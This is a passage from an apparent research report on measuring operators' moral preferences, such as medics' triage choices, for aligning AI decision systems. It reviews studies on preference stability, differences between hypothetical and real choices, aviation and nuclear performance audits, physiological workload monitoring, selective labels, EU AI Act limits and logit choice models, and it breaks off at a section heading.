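Cohn and colleagues have not reported repeating identical probes to measure how much a medic's answers vary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this for kidney allocation, though with members of the public, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked participants to compare 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers ran two studies and excluded people who had answered fewer than half of the questions, which left 19 of the 30 people who enrolled in one study and 52 of the 82 in the other.

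In one hard case from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and has an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited two years less and is heavier. The group split 53% to 47%. Individuals were also inconsistent when the case was repeated, giving their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. This average was similar for the other two hard cases and at least 99% for the three easy ones. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

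Participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so a machine that always gave that answer would still disagree with them about one time in seven. This limits how accurate any profile can be. A researcher who asks only once does worse, because the single answer may be the unusual one. Given the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for the hard cases, two answers picked at random from the same person to the same case would differ nearly a fifth of the time.

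Carelessness does not explain this inconsistency well. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to correct fewer than 2% of them, so accidental choices were rare. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for their usual ones in the case above. The best predictor of a stable answer was the gap between the two patients' scores under the participant's own fitted weights, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for the hard cases. People therefore changed their answers most when the decision was close by their own standards. In the Moment was designed to study decisions like these, so answers to its probes are likely to be less consistent than answers to a survey of everyday triage.

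Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. The table gives the average agreement for logistic regression, one of the two types of model they used.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different participants | 79.9% | 77.7% |
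| A simulated participant who never breaks a fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

The bottom row shows how much disagreement comes from limited data. Even someone who applies a rule perfectly appears to change between sessions, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule exactly. Real participants agree with themselves about six points less than that. They agree with themselves only about five points more often than they agree with other people, which is a small margin for a method meant to capture an individual. The true margin is probably larger, because the researchers compared different participants using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and those models are less noisy.

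Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the scenario, and most often when the patients' features favoured different choices. Models of a person's choices agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), so time explained very little of the disagreement over a period of about a week.

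The more consistent participants tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that a designer should train on the later answers if people had clarified their views, but on the earlier ones if they were tired. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons.

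Of the 404 participants, 153 were in the less stable half both for how consistently they answered repeated questions and for how closely their models agreed. Neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher when predicting this group's choices than when predicting those of the most stable group. Some of this gap is inevitable, because the researchers had grouped people by how unpredictable they were. But errors for the unstable group also rose with the number of questions since training, significantly so for three of the four sessions used for training, so a profile of such a person goes out of date within days.

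None of these participants allocated kidneys professionally. Doctrine and practice may make medics' answers steadier, but someone would have to repeat the probes with medics to find out.

### Preferences formed while answering

Asking people for their reasons can change the preference a researcher is trying to measure. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed their minds, while explaining themselves, about whether a feature was relevant. One had ruled out considering how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, but when choosing between two hypothetical patients began to treat working hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". A survey that asked only the opening question would have recorded the wrong value. It is harder to tell whether the later answer was the participant's view all along or one they had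 just formed.

People will also give reasons for views they never held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions, secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after each person had answered, and then asked them to discuss their answers. Of the participants, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Hall et al. call this choice blindness. Some people may have gone along with the altered page out of politeness, and an opinion on a survey is easier to change than a medic's habit. But the result weakens the proposal to use people's reasons to tell a change of values from noise, because people can fluently explain either one.

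Some people refuse to make a trade-off at all. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) described a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him for deliberating at length, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock calls trading a life for money a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. He calls a choice between two lives a tragic trade-off.

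Triage probes mostly pose tragic trade-offs, which people can consider openly without losing respect. But a medic asked in front of researchers to weigh a casualty's life against the cost of supplies has a reason to reject the exchange at once, whatever they do when supplies run low. If the medic always rejects it, policy capturing can't recover an exchange rate, and the researchers learn only that the rate lies beyond the range they tested. A machine still has to ration the supplies, so its designer would have to get the rate from another source.

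### Hypothetical choices and real ones

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports a direct test of whether hypothetical choices predict real ones. The experiment was a live version of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Participants believed that five mice in a cage were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to one mouse in another cage instead. No mouse received a shock. A separate group only imagined the situation and said what they would do.

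In the imagined version, 34% refused to shock the single mouse, compared with 16% in the version that participants thought was real. Those in the latter version had answered standard hypothetical dilemmas beforehand. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how they felt about the decision.

As a group, participants in the experiment were more willing to cause harm for a greater benefit when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A designer could correct for that shift if it were the same size for everyone. However, participants' answers also did not predict what each of them would do. This is a more serious problem, because a profile is supposed to distinguish one operator from another, and correcting the average does not help with that.

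However, the evidence for that failure is weaker than it sounds. The researchers used dilemmas mostly about human lives to predict an act towards mice, and nobody answered the hypothetical mouse question before facing the real mice. Each participant also acted only once. A single act is an unreliable measure of a disposition, and unreliable measures hide real relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the act)

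Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation is 0.6, the set of dilemmas has a reliability of 0.8 and the single button press has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would then be only 0.29, which an experiment with few refusals could easily fail to detect.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected more broadly in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, citing studies in which hypothetical answers were associated with real behaviour. They also argued that psychologists use trolley dilemmas mainly to learn how moral thinking works, much as vision scientists use optical illusions. That is a fair defence of the dilemmas as a research tool, but it does little to support training a machine on the answers.

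Virtual reality lets researchers study actions that would be unethical to stage. Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, gave the same people the same dilemmas as text and in a desktop virtual environment, in separate sessions. In the text version, many participants rejected sacrificing one person to save more people, but they made that sacrifice in the virtual version, which also aroused them more. The size of the discrepancy depended on which version they saw first, so the earlier session influenced the later one. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, found a shift in the same direction when participants could push a virtual person off a footbridge to save others.

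In these experiments and the one with mice, people were readier to sacrifice one for several when they acted than when they judged. A designer who relied on written answers might therefore build a machine that is more reluctant to make that sacrifice than the people it is meant to resemble. It is less clear that the same is true in triage, because a medic who leaves the critical casualty withholds help but does not injure anyone, and may have practised that decision many times.

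Time pressure is another difference between a questionnaire and a working day. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people drove a virtual car towards obstacles in two lanes and chose which to hit. The obstacles were objects, animals and people, and participants had either four seconds or one second to decide. A model that gave each kind of obstacle a single value described the choices well, but people chose less consistently when they had one second.

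The researchers took this as an argument for letting an algorithm make such decisions, since it can apply values that people hold but cannot apply reliably in a hurry. The argument works if drivers would stand by their slower choices. A profile from unhurried probes could therefore be a good training target for a machine but a poor forecast of what the operator would do in an emergency.

### From desktop probes to virtual triage

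In the Moment tested its own profiles in this way. McVay and colleagues measured attributes with desktop probes, then tested whether the scores predicted behaviour in open-world virtual reality, where participants move around a scene and decide what to do without a fixed list of options. This is a harder test than matching answers to another set of probes, because the medic has to find the casualties and recognise for themselves that there is a choice to make.

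They report that the scores predicted behaviour, and they list five kinds of effect, which concern the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, the tags that mark each casualty's priority, proximity, and the response to a threat introduced into the scene. The attributes were the four from their trust trial. A link between one of them, concern for personal safety, and the response to a threat would be especially useful, because a medic might hesitate to admit that concern in an interview.

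McVay and colleagues give no sample size or effect sizes for this test, so it is unclear how strongly the attributes predict behaviour. The correlations of a little over 0.2 in their trust trial are between alignment and trust, so they do not measure this. Suppose that two medics differ on an attribute, and a researcher predicts that the higher scorer will also show more of the matching behaviour. If the correlation is 0.2 and the distributions are bell-shaped, the prediction is right about 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If the correlation is 0.5, it is right 67% of the time.

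Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour make 20 pairings, so at the usual 5% significance level, one would on average look significant by chance alone. The result would be much stronger if the researchers had named the expected pairings in advance. They could have predicted, for example, that medics' preference for their own unit would affect whom they treat first but not how they respond to gunfire.

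On present evidence, the best predictor of someone's choices is their earlier choices in the same format. Boerstler and colleagues fitted two types of model to each participant's kidney choices. The more flexible type reached an average accuracy of about 90%, though many of the comparisons were easy. Reported values predict choices less accurately. People can often say which considerations matter most to them, but they are unreliable about how much each one counts and about the minor ones. Incident interviews reveal the cues that experts use, but no study in this literature has shown that the interviews predict an individual's next decision. Answers to written dilemmas about sacrificing one person for several do not match how often people actually do it, and have not reliably identified who will.

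Desktop triage probes fall somewhere between these. They have an advantage over trolley problems because they share a subject and a population with the conduct they are supposed to predict, and the virtual-reality result suggests that they capture something real. But no lives are at stake in virtual reality either, and no published study has compared medics' scores with what the same medics do for real casualties.

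## Measuring operators during live work

Researchers would need a record of a medic at work to test whether the medic's profile predicts what they do for real casualties. A sensor or an observer first picks up an event, and someone stores it with a time. An analyst then estimates what the medic knew and could have done, and only after that can anyone judge the conduct. Errors enter at every step, and aviation and the nuclear industry have each built a working system for dealing with them.

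### From an event to a judgement

An airliner's crew learn of wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, as they approach a runway. They can land anyway or go around, which means breaking off the approach and trying again. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives the decision to continue as an example of a crew error. The decision is partly about values, because going around takes extra time and fuel. ICAO describes every operational decision as a compromise between production and safety, and suggests that skill in managing that compromise distinguishes experts.

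The analyst first has to decide what counts as an event. Taking over from the autopilot leaves an obvious trace, but a crew that considers going around and then carries on may leave none, in which case its flight will look the same as that of a crew that never considered it.

Sensors and observers miss different things. Flight recorders show how often and where aircraft exceed a limit, but not what the pilots did beforehand. An observer can hear the pilots talk but, while taking notes, may miss a pilot glancing at the fuel gauge.

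Timing errors can reverse the apparent order of events. If a pilot responds to a warning after 1.5 seconds, but the audio recording's clock is two seconds behind the flight data's, the pilot will seem to have responded half a second before the warning.

Estimating what the crew knew is harder, because they may not have noticed a warning on a display. The analyst also needs to know which options the crew had. A crew that is very short of fuel may have no safe way to go around.

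Finally, people who judge an operator's conduct usually know how it turned out. ICAO warns that accident investigators start from a bad outcome and work back to a decision they already regard as bad, although the crew decided without knowing the outcome.

Small errors add up over these steps. If each of the five is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for only about 77% of decisions.

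### What the instruments record

Each instrument helps with a different part of the chain.

| Instrument | What it records | Use in live work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and response times | What the operator did and how quickly | Yes | Nobody may know when the operator first saw the problem |
| Gaze tracking | Where the eyes point | Yes, with cameras or special glasses | People can look at something without noticing it |
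| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | The operator's own ratings of workload | After the task | One set of ratings covers the whole task |
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | Answers to questions while the task is frozen | No, simulators only | The interruption and the questions can change what the operator does next |
| Heart signals | Heart rate and its variation | Yes | Physical effort changes them too |
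| Brain signals, usually by electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | With difficulty | Movement disturbs them, and people differ |

Response times can show that a decision was close. In the kidney-allocation studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones. Response times are harder to interpret during live work, because a medic who hesitates may be weighing two lives or waiting for a colleague to move out of the way.

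SAGAT gives the most direct estimate of what an operator knew. The researcher stops the simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what is present, what it means and what will happen next. In a triage exercise, the researcher might ask how many casualties there are and which is getting worse, then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Researchers can't use this method in a real emergency because they can't pause it and have no complete record of the actual situation to check the answers against.

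NASA-TLX deals with how hard the work felt. The operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, the operator also picks the more important item from each of the 15 possible pairs, and the number of times an item wins becomes its weight:

workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here r₁ to r₆ are the ratings and w₁ to w₆ are the weights. The method relies on people knowing what made a task hard for them, and research on judgement gives some reason to doubt that they do. It also cannot show when during an hour's work an operator was overloaded.

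Heart and brain signals are continuous, so they could fill that gap. They might help explain a choice, although they do not measure values. A medic may treat the nearest casualty because they think that casualty should come first, or because they are too overloaded to look at the others. The choice belongs in a value ranking only in the first case.

### Physiological estimates for unfamiliar people

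A workload monitor is of little use if it works only for the people whose data it was trained on. Researchers usually check for this with leave-one-subject-out testing, in which they train a model on every participant except one, test it on that person, and repeat for each participant.

Weaker tests can give much higher accuracy. *Practical flow state detection* (2026) used portable EEG headbands to detect flow, a state of absorbed concentration. It reports 97% accuracy when the same people could appear in both the training and the test data, but at most 82.75% for people who were not in the training data. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) explains that a model tested the easier way can learn to recognise individuals' signals instead of signs of mental effort that other people share.

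Average accuracy can also hide a model's failures on particular people. In *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025), researchers trained an EEG model on 18 people and tested it on a nineteenth. Its accuracy ranged from 0.00% to 99.94%, depending on who was left out, so they switched to models fitted to each individual. A hospital could do the same, but it would have to collect labelled data from each medic before it could monitor them.

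*ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which includes tests on air traffic controllers, attributes such failures to differences in anatomy and physiology that change the EEG signal even when the workload is identical. The number of people tested also matters. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) tests its models only on people absent from training, but draws them all from a group of five, so its 20 rounds of testing reuse the same few people.

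Wearable sensors have given moderate results. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) estimated stress and effort in 21 people, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.711 on unseen participants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each category, so guessing between two categories would score 0.5. A monitor with this accuracy would be clearly better than chance, but it would make a poor alarm. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 100 minutes out of 1,000, and the monitor classifies both overloaded and normal minutes correctly 71.1% of the time. It will raise about 71 correct alarms and 260 false ones, so roughly one in five will be right.

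Task performance can be a better measure of an operator's workload than facial movement. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) tested workload models on each of 72 people in turn. Accuracy was 41.6% with one set of facial-movement measures, 51.3% with task performance and 52.9% with both. A researcher who already logs task performance would gain little from adding a camera.

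These results come from different tasks and categories, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. None of the methods is good enough to establish that a particular choice was due to overload when the medic was not in the model's training data.

### Observers in the cockpit

In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on scheduled flights. The University of Texas at Austin developed the method in 1991 with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because researchers and airlines wanted to know whether pilots applied their teamwork training. Audits at more than ten airlines showed that teamwork on real flights was quite different from that in training. In 1997 the university worked with Continental Airlines to extend the method to the handling of threats and errors, according to the FAA.

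A threat is an external problem, such as bad weather or a mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from the rules or from what people intended or expected. Observers note each error, whether the crew caught it, made it worse or failed to respond, and the result. They record even a wrong altitude setting that a pilot corrects at once. They also describe what the crew did well, which accident investigators rarely have reason to do.

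Pilots have reason to distrust such a scheme, so most of its rules are meant to earn their trust. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together. The crew can turn an observer away without giving a reason. Observers leave out names, flight numbers, dates and anything else that could identify the crew, and send their forms to the university rather than the airline. ICAO reported that the university's researchers had made over 6,000 observations and that nobody had used any of them to discipline a pilot.

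Three or four representatives of the airline's departments and the pilots' association then check the raw data. If an observer recorded an error because a crew omitted a spoken callout that the airline's manual does not require, the representatives delete it. This makes the record consistent within one airline, but the same omission could be an error at another airline whose manual requires the callout. Anyone who pooled the two airlines' records would have to allow for that difference.

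Most LOSA categories cover broken rules, badly executed procedures, poor communication or a lack of skill. The category closest to triage is the operational decision error, a decision that no rule or procedure standardises and that unnecessarily compromises safety. The crew must also have done at least one of the following: rejected a reasonable, more cautious option, failed to say the decision aloud, or failed to make good use of the time they had to evaluate it.

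The word "unnecessarily" involves a value judgement. An observer who cares less about delays than the crew does will see more unnecessary risk. But an observer can check whether the pilots discussed the decision, or used the time they had, without knowing which option was right. Researchers could use similar checks in triage. Two medics may choose different casualties after looking at all the available information, and a third may make the same choice as one of them without looking at any of it.

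LOSA also reveals habits that other records miss. Pilots develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures, and these become so normal that nobody reports them. ICAO calls this the normalisation of deviance. A machine trained on unedited records of normal flights would learn the shortcuts along with the good judgement, so its designers would have to decide which shortcuts to keep.

Pilots agree to take part because the audit is anonymous, but this also prevents an analyst from linking one captain's decisions across several flights to build an individual profile. An audit can therefore provide a baseline for a group, as In the Moment's first phase required, but not for the single trusted person in its second phase.

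ICAO recommends observing about 50 randomly selected crews for a large fleet, and treats fewer than 25 as case studies. Fifty crews are far too few to measure rare events, but enough to measure common behaviour. If 20% of the crews make a certain error, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way.

### Control-room crews in simulators

Simulators let researchers study rare events by staging them. Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear accident need to know how often operators fail at particular actions, but have lacked good data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects records from simulators in SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application). *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes how the NRC developed the system under an agreement with the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant, so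 that trainers could use it in their normal programme.

Plant operators already practise emergencies in simulators, and the SACADA software collects data from those sessions. A trainer uses it to write a scenario and describe its circumstances. The crew work through the scenario, then discuss their performance with the trainer, and the software stores the results of the discussion. The NRC explains that participation is voluntary, that plants get the software free, and that it can send their data to a central database at Idaho National Laboratory.

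The database separates the work into five functions: detecting alarms, reading meters, diagnosing the situation, deciding how to respond and carrying out actions. The NRC has released data up to March 2019 in five files, one for each function, with the circumstances of each performance. Unlike most records of conduct, these files let an analyst see whether a crew that took the wrong action missed the alarm, misunderstood the situation or chose badly after understanding it. In triage, a similar record could distinguish a medic who overlooked a casualty from one who saw the casualty and chose another.

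Engineers want to turn these records into human error probabilities (HEPs), the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities. In *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018) looked for an algorithm that could do this. Simple division is not enough, because even a large database has few records of any single action. One set of SACADA data contained 25,784 crew performances on 2,014 actions, or about 13 per action. Analysts therefore need to combine actions performed in similar circumstances, and the estimate depends on which circumstances they treat as similar.

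SACADA is also limited as a model for an ethical baseline because its trainers assess crews against training objectives, so there is usually an agreed idea of good performance. That is appropriate for a reactor alarm but not for a choice between two casualties with an equal claim to help. A triage version would need to record which casualty the medic chose and why, without grading the choice. The doubts about whether people choose in a simulator as they would in real life would also apply.

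### Rare decisions and the rule of three

A hospital that wanted to show its medics make fewer than one wrong decision in 1,000 would need a very large number of decisions. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n faultless decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out an error rate of p, with 95% confidence, once this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

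Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p = 0.001, the hospital needs about 3,000 faultless decisions. A medic who makes two hard decisions per shift would need 1,500 shifts, or nearly seven years at 220 shifts a year. One wrong decision raises the requirement to about 4,700 decisions. Comparing automated cars with human drivers on fatal crashes is difficult for the same reason.

The same calculation shows the limits of the two working systems. If none of 50 audited crews makes a particular error, as many as 6% of crews in the fleet could still be making it. After 13 faultless performances of one SACADA action, the failure rate could still be as high as 21%.

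Fifty medics could together make 3,000 hard decisions in 30 shifts each, but the result would then apply to the group, and a group with a good record could still include one careless medic. Each medic would have made only 60 decisions, and even 60 faultless decisions are compatible with an individual error rate of nearly 5%.

The calculation also requires people to agree on what a wrong decision is. They don't agree on the hardest triage choices, and there the researcher wants to measure a tendency instead of an error rate, which takes far fewer decisions. At two decisions per shift, matching Cohn and colleagues' estimate of 30 to 50 probes per person would take 15 to 25 shifts. However, the casualties' injuries, pain and waiting times all vary at once in real cases, so most choices will provide weaker evidence about any one attribute than a probe does.

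### How observation changes conduct

People may behave differently when they know someone is recording them. ICAO considers behaviour during training and formal checks only an approximation of behaviour at other times. Pilots in training go "by the book", partly because there is no schedule to keep. A comparison of monitoring methods published by the Flight Safety Foundation argues that pilots in a formal check are under pressure to fake competence because they can be punished for failing.

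LOSA removes the threat of punishment, but the observer is still in the cockpit. ICAO advises observers to be like "a fly on the wall" and to write only brief notes during the flight. An airline could test whether this works by comparing flight-recorder data from flights with and without an observer. Because the audit records omit flight numbers and dates, a trusted third party would have to keep a list linking each record to its flight.

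Voluntary participation creates another bias. If 20 in every 100 crews take a certain shortcut, and half of those 20 refuse an observer while everyone else agrees, observers would see 10 of 90 crews take it, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. ICAO tells airlines to treat an unusually high number of refusals as a sign that pilots do not trust the scheme, but even a modest number can distort the results if the crews who refuse behave differently from those who agree.

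If operators behave differently when observed, the effect on a machine depends on whether the record is used to train it or to evaluate it. A medic who normally favours casualties from their own unit may treat them impartially while an observer is watching. A machine trained on that record would be fairer than the medic usually is, which might be welcome. But if evaluators judge a machine against the record, they hold it to a stricter standard than the medic normally meets.

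### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a medic treats the survivable casualty and the critical one dies, nobody learns whether treatment would have saved the critical one. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a record contains outcomes only for the options that people took.

The best-known study of the problem, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), concerns bail in the United States. Judges decide whether to jail defendants or release them before trial, largely by predicting what each would do if released. The study compared their decisions with those of an algorithm that makes the same prediction. The researchers could see whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released.

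Their approach partly relied on the fact that cases reach judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judge. If 12 of the algorithm's group and 16 of the strict judge's group commit crimes, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate.

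In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They also found that these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

Both figures are estimates of what would happen under a policy that no court tried. To jail fewer people, or to jail different people at the same overall rate, the algorithm has to release some defendants whom judges jailed, and researchers cannot observe what those defendants would have done if released. Judges may also have had information missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

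Judges may also care about things that the algorithm did not predict. Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial inequity, but a judge could also care about a defendant's children. The simulation shows what the algorithm could achieve if a court prioritized less crime or less jailing, but someone still has to decide which the court should prefer.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that an AI system would have refused, the lender could see whether the borrower repaid. When the officer refused an application that the system would have approved, there was no loan and nothing to observe. For that second group, researchers can calculate only a best and a worst case, and the gap between them is:

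gap = (1 + ℓ) × share of cases that the officer refused and the system would approve

Here ℓ is the loss from refusing a good borrower, relative to the loss from approving a bad one. If the group makes up 10% of applications and the two mistakes are equally bad, the gap is 0.2, so the system could be anywhere from 10 percentage points worse than the officer to 10 points better on these cases. If refusing a good borrower is three times as bad as approving a bad one, the gap doubles to 0.4. The amount of uncertainty therefore depends on a value judgement.

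D'Amour's article comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who narrow this gap with a randomised trial. People make all the decisions, some with AI advice and some without. Because the two groups approve different cases, together they reveal more outcomes than either does alone.

The method is difficult to apply to triage because it assumes that a decision about one case does not affect the outcome of another. That can hold for loans, where lending to one person need not change whether someone else repays, but a medic who spends ten minutes on one casualty has less time for the others. Researchers could instead compare whole shifts, if the rota assigns medics without regard to how many casualties are likely to arrive. They might then learn whether more people survive under medics who favour survivable casualties, but not whether those medics were right to leave the others.

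### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act restricts what employers may infer from these measurements. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that this includes typing patterns. It does not include the content of written text, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying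 banned AI uses* gives the example of a system that may detect that someone is smiling but may not conclude that the person is happy.

A plain log of a medic's choices is therefore outside the ban. So is a system that detects fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, because the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions. It is less clear whether the ban covers systems that measure mental workload. The Act's examples of emotions do not include workload, but the Commission wants the term read broadly, and a system that reports stress comes closer to detecting an emotion than one that reports tiredness.

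Employers cannot rely on the medical and safety exception to monitor general wellbeing. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that a system to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned. The exception also depends on the system's purpose. An employer could plausibly use it for a monitor that warns when an air traffic controller is dangerously stressed, but it would be harder to justify inferring the controller's stress to train a machine to imitate them.

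Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, which matter more here than most emotions. The Commission says it does. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argues that the ban is narrower because the prohibition itself mentions only emotions. An AI system that infers from a medic's eye movements whom the medic intends to treat next could be illegal on the Commission's reading but permissible on the think tank's.

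Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover counts as high-risk under the Act, as do systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The EU did not relax any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the ban on inferring emotions still applies. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could measure its medics in ways that a civilian hospital could not.

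In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a system outside the ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer must have a legal basis for monitoring workers, tell them the purpose and collect only the data that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Heart and brain recordings that reveal something about a person's health have extra protection.

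Truly anonymous records fall outside the GDPR, so a LOSA-style audit can avoid many of these duties if nobody can work out which crew it describes. The duties do apply to a profile of a named medic, so the hospital would need to justify collecting it. If the profile was made to train the medic, the hospital would need a further justification to use it later to train a machine.

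## Inferring value rankings from observed choices

To infer values from a record of choices, researchers need a model of how a person's values lead to their choices, and the same record can yield different values under different models.

### The logit model

Researchers often start with the logit choice model. It gives each option a value, which is a weighted sum of features such as a casualty's chance of being saved and level of pain. The higher an option's value, the more likely the person is to choose it. For a medic choosing between casualties A and B:

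P(A) = e^(βV_A) / (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B))

V_A and V_B are the values of treating each casualty, and β is a consistency parameter. If β is zero, the medic chooses at random. If β is very large, the medic almost always picks the option with the higher value, however small the difference. The formula can be rearranged:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (V_A − V_B)

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Suppose a medic faces 100 similar pairs of casualties and treats the survivable one 80 times. The log-odds are ln(80/20), or about 1.39, which determines only the product of the medic's consistency and the value gap, or strength of preference. A careful medic with a weak preference might have a consistency of 4 and a value gap of 0.35, while a careless medic with a strong preference might have a consistency of 0.5 and a value gap of 2.8. Both products are 1.4, so each medic would treat the survivable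 casualty about 80 times in 100. With 100 choices, the 95% range for the product runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. More choices of the same kind would narrow that range but would not separate the two factors.

This is often harmless, because β multiplies every weight equally and so doesn't change their ratios. If the fitted weights are 0.06 per percentage point of survival and 0.12 per point of pain, the medic treats one point of pain as worth two percentage points of survival, whatever β is. It becomes a problem when someone compares or combines the weights of different people. A hospital that averaged the fitted weights of a careful medic and a careless one would give the careful medic more influence, even if the careless one cared more about pain and survival.

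The model also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows. Another medic might always prefer the survivable casualty but be so distracted in 40% of cases that they pick at random. That medic would also treat the survivable casualty 80 times in 100. The difference would appear in easy cases, where the logit model predicts almost no mistakes but the distracted medic would still pick the worse option a fifth of the time.

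### Strict orderings and weighted sums

Researchers who use the logit model usually assume that people add considerations up. A medic could instead follow a strict ordering, in which one consideration always comes first and the next only breaks ties. In the invented cases below, the strict ordering ranks casualties first by the chance that treatment saves them, then by pain. The weighted sum adds that chance, in percentage points, to twice the pain score out of 10.

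| Case | Casualty A | Casualty B | Strict ordering | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 70% chance, pain 3 | 40% chance, pain 6 | A | A (76 to 52) |
| Observed | 50% chance, pain 2 | 50% chance, pain 8 | B | B (66 to 54) |
| Observed | 60% chance, pain 5 | 30% chance, pain 9 | A | A (70 to 48) |
| New | 52% chance, pain 2 | 50% chance, pain 9 | A | B (68 to 56) |

A medic who chose A, B and A in the observed cases could be following either rule. In the new case, a machine built on the strict ordering would leave someone in severe pain to gain two percentage points.

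Any pain weight above 0 and below 7.5 fits the three observed choices. If the weight is below about 0.29, the weighted sum also picks A in the new case, as a strict ordering would. Because a small enough weight gives the same choices as a strict ordering in any finite set of cases, no such set can prove that a medic's ordering is strict. However, if a medic reliably picked B in the new case, that would show the ordering is not strict.

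### A choice model of driving dilemmas

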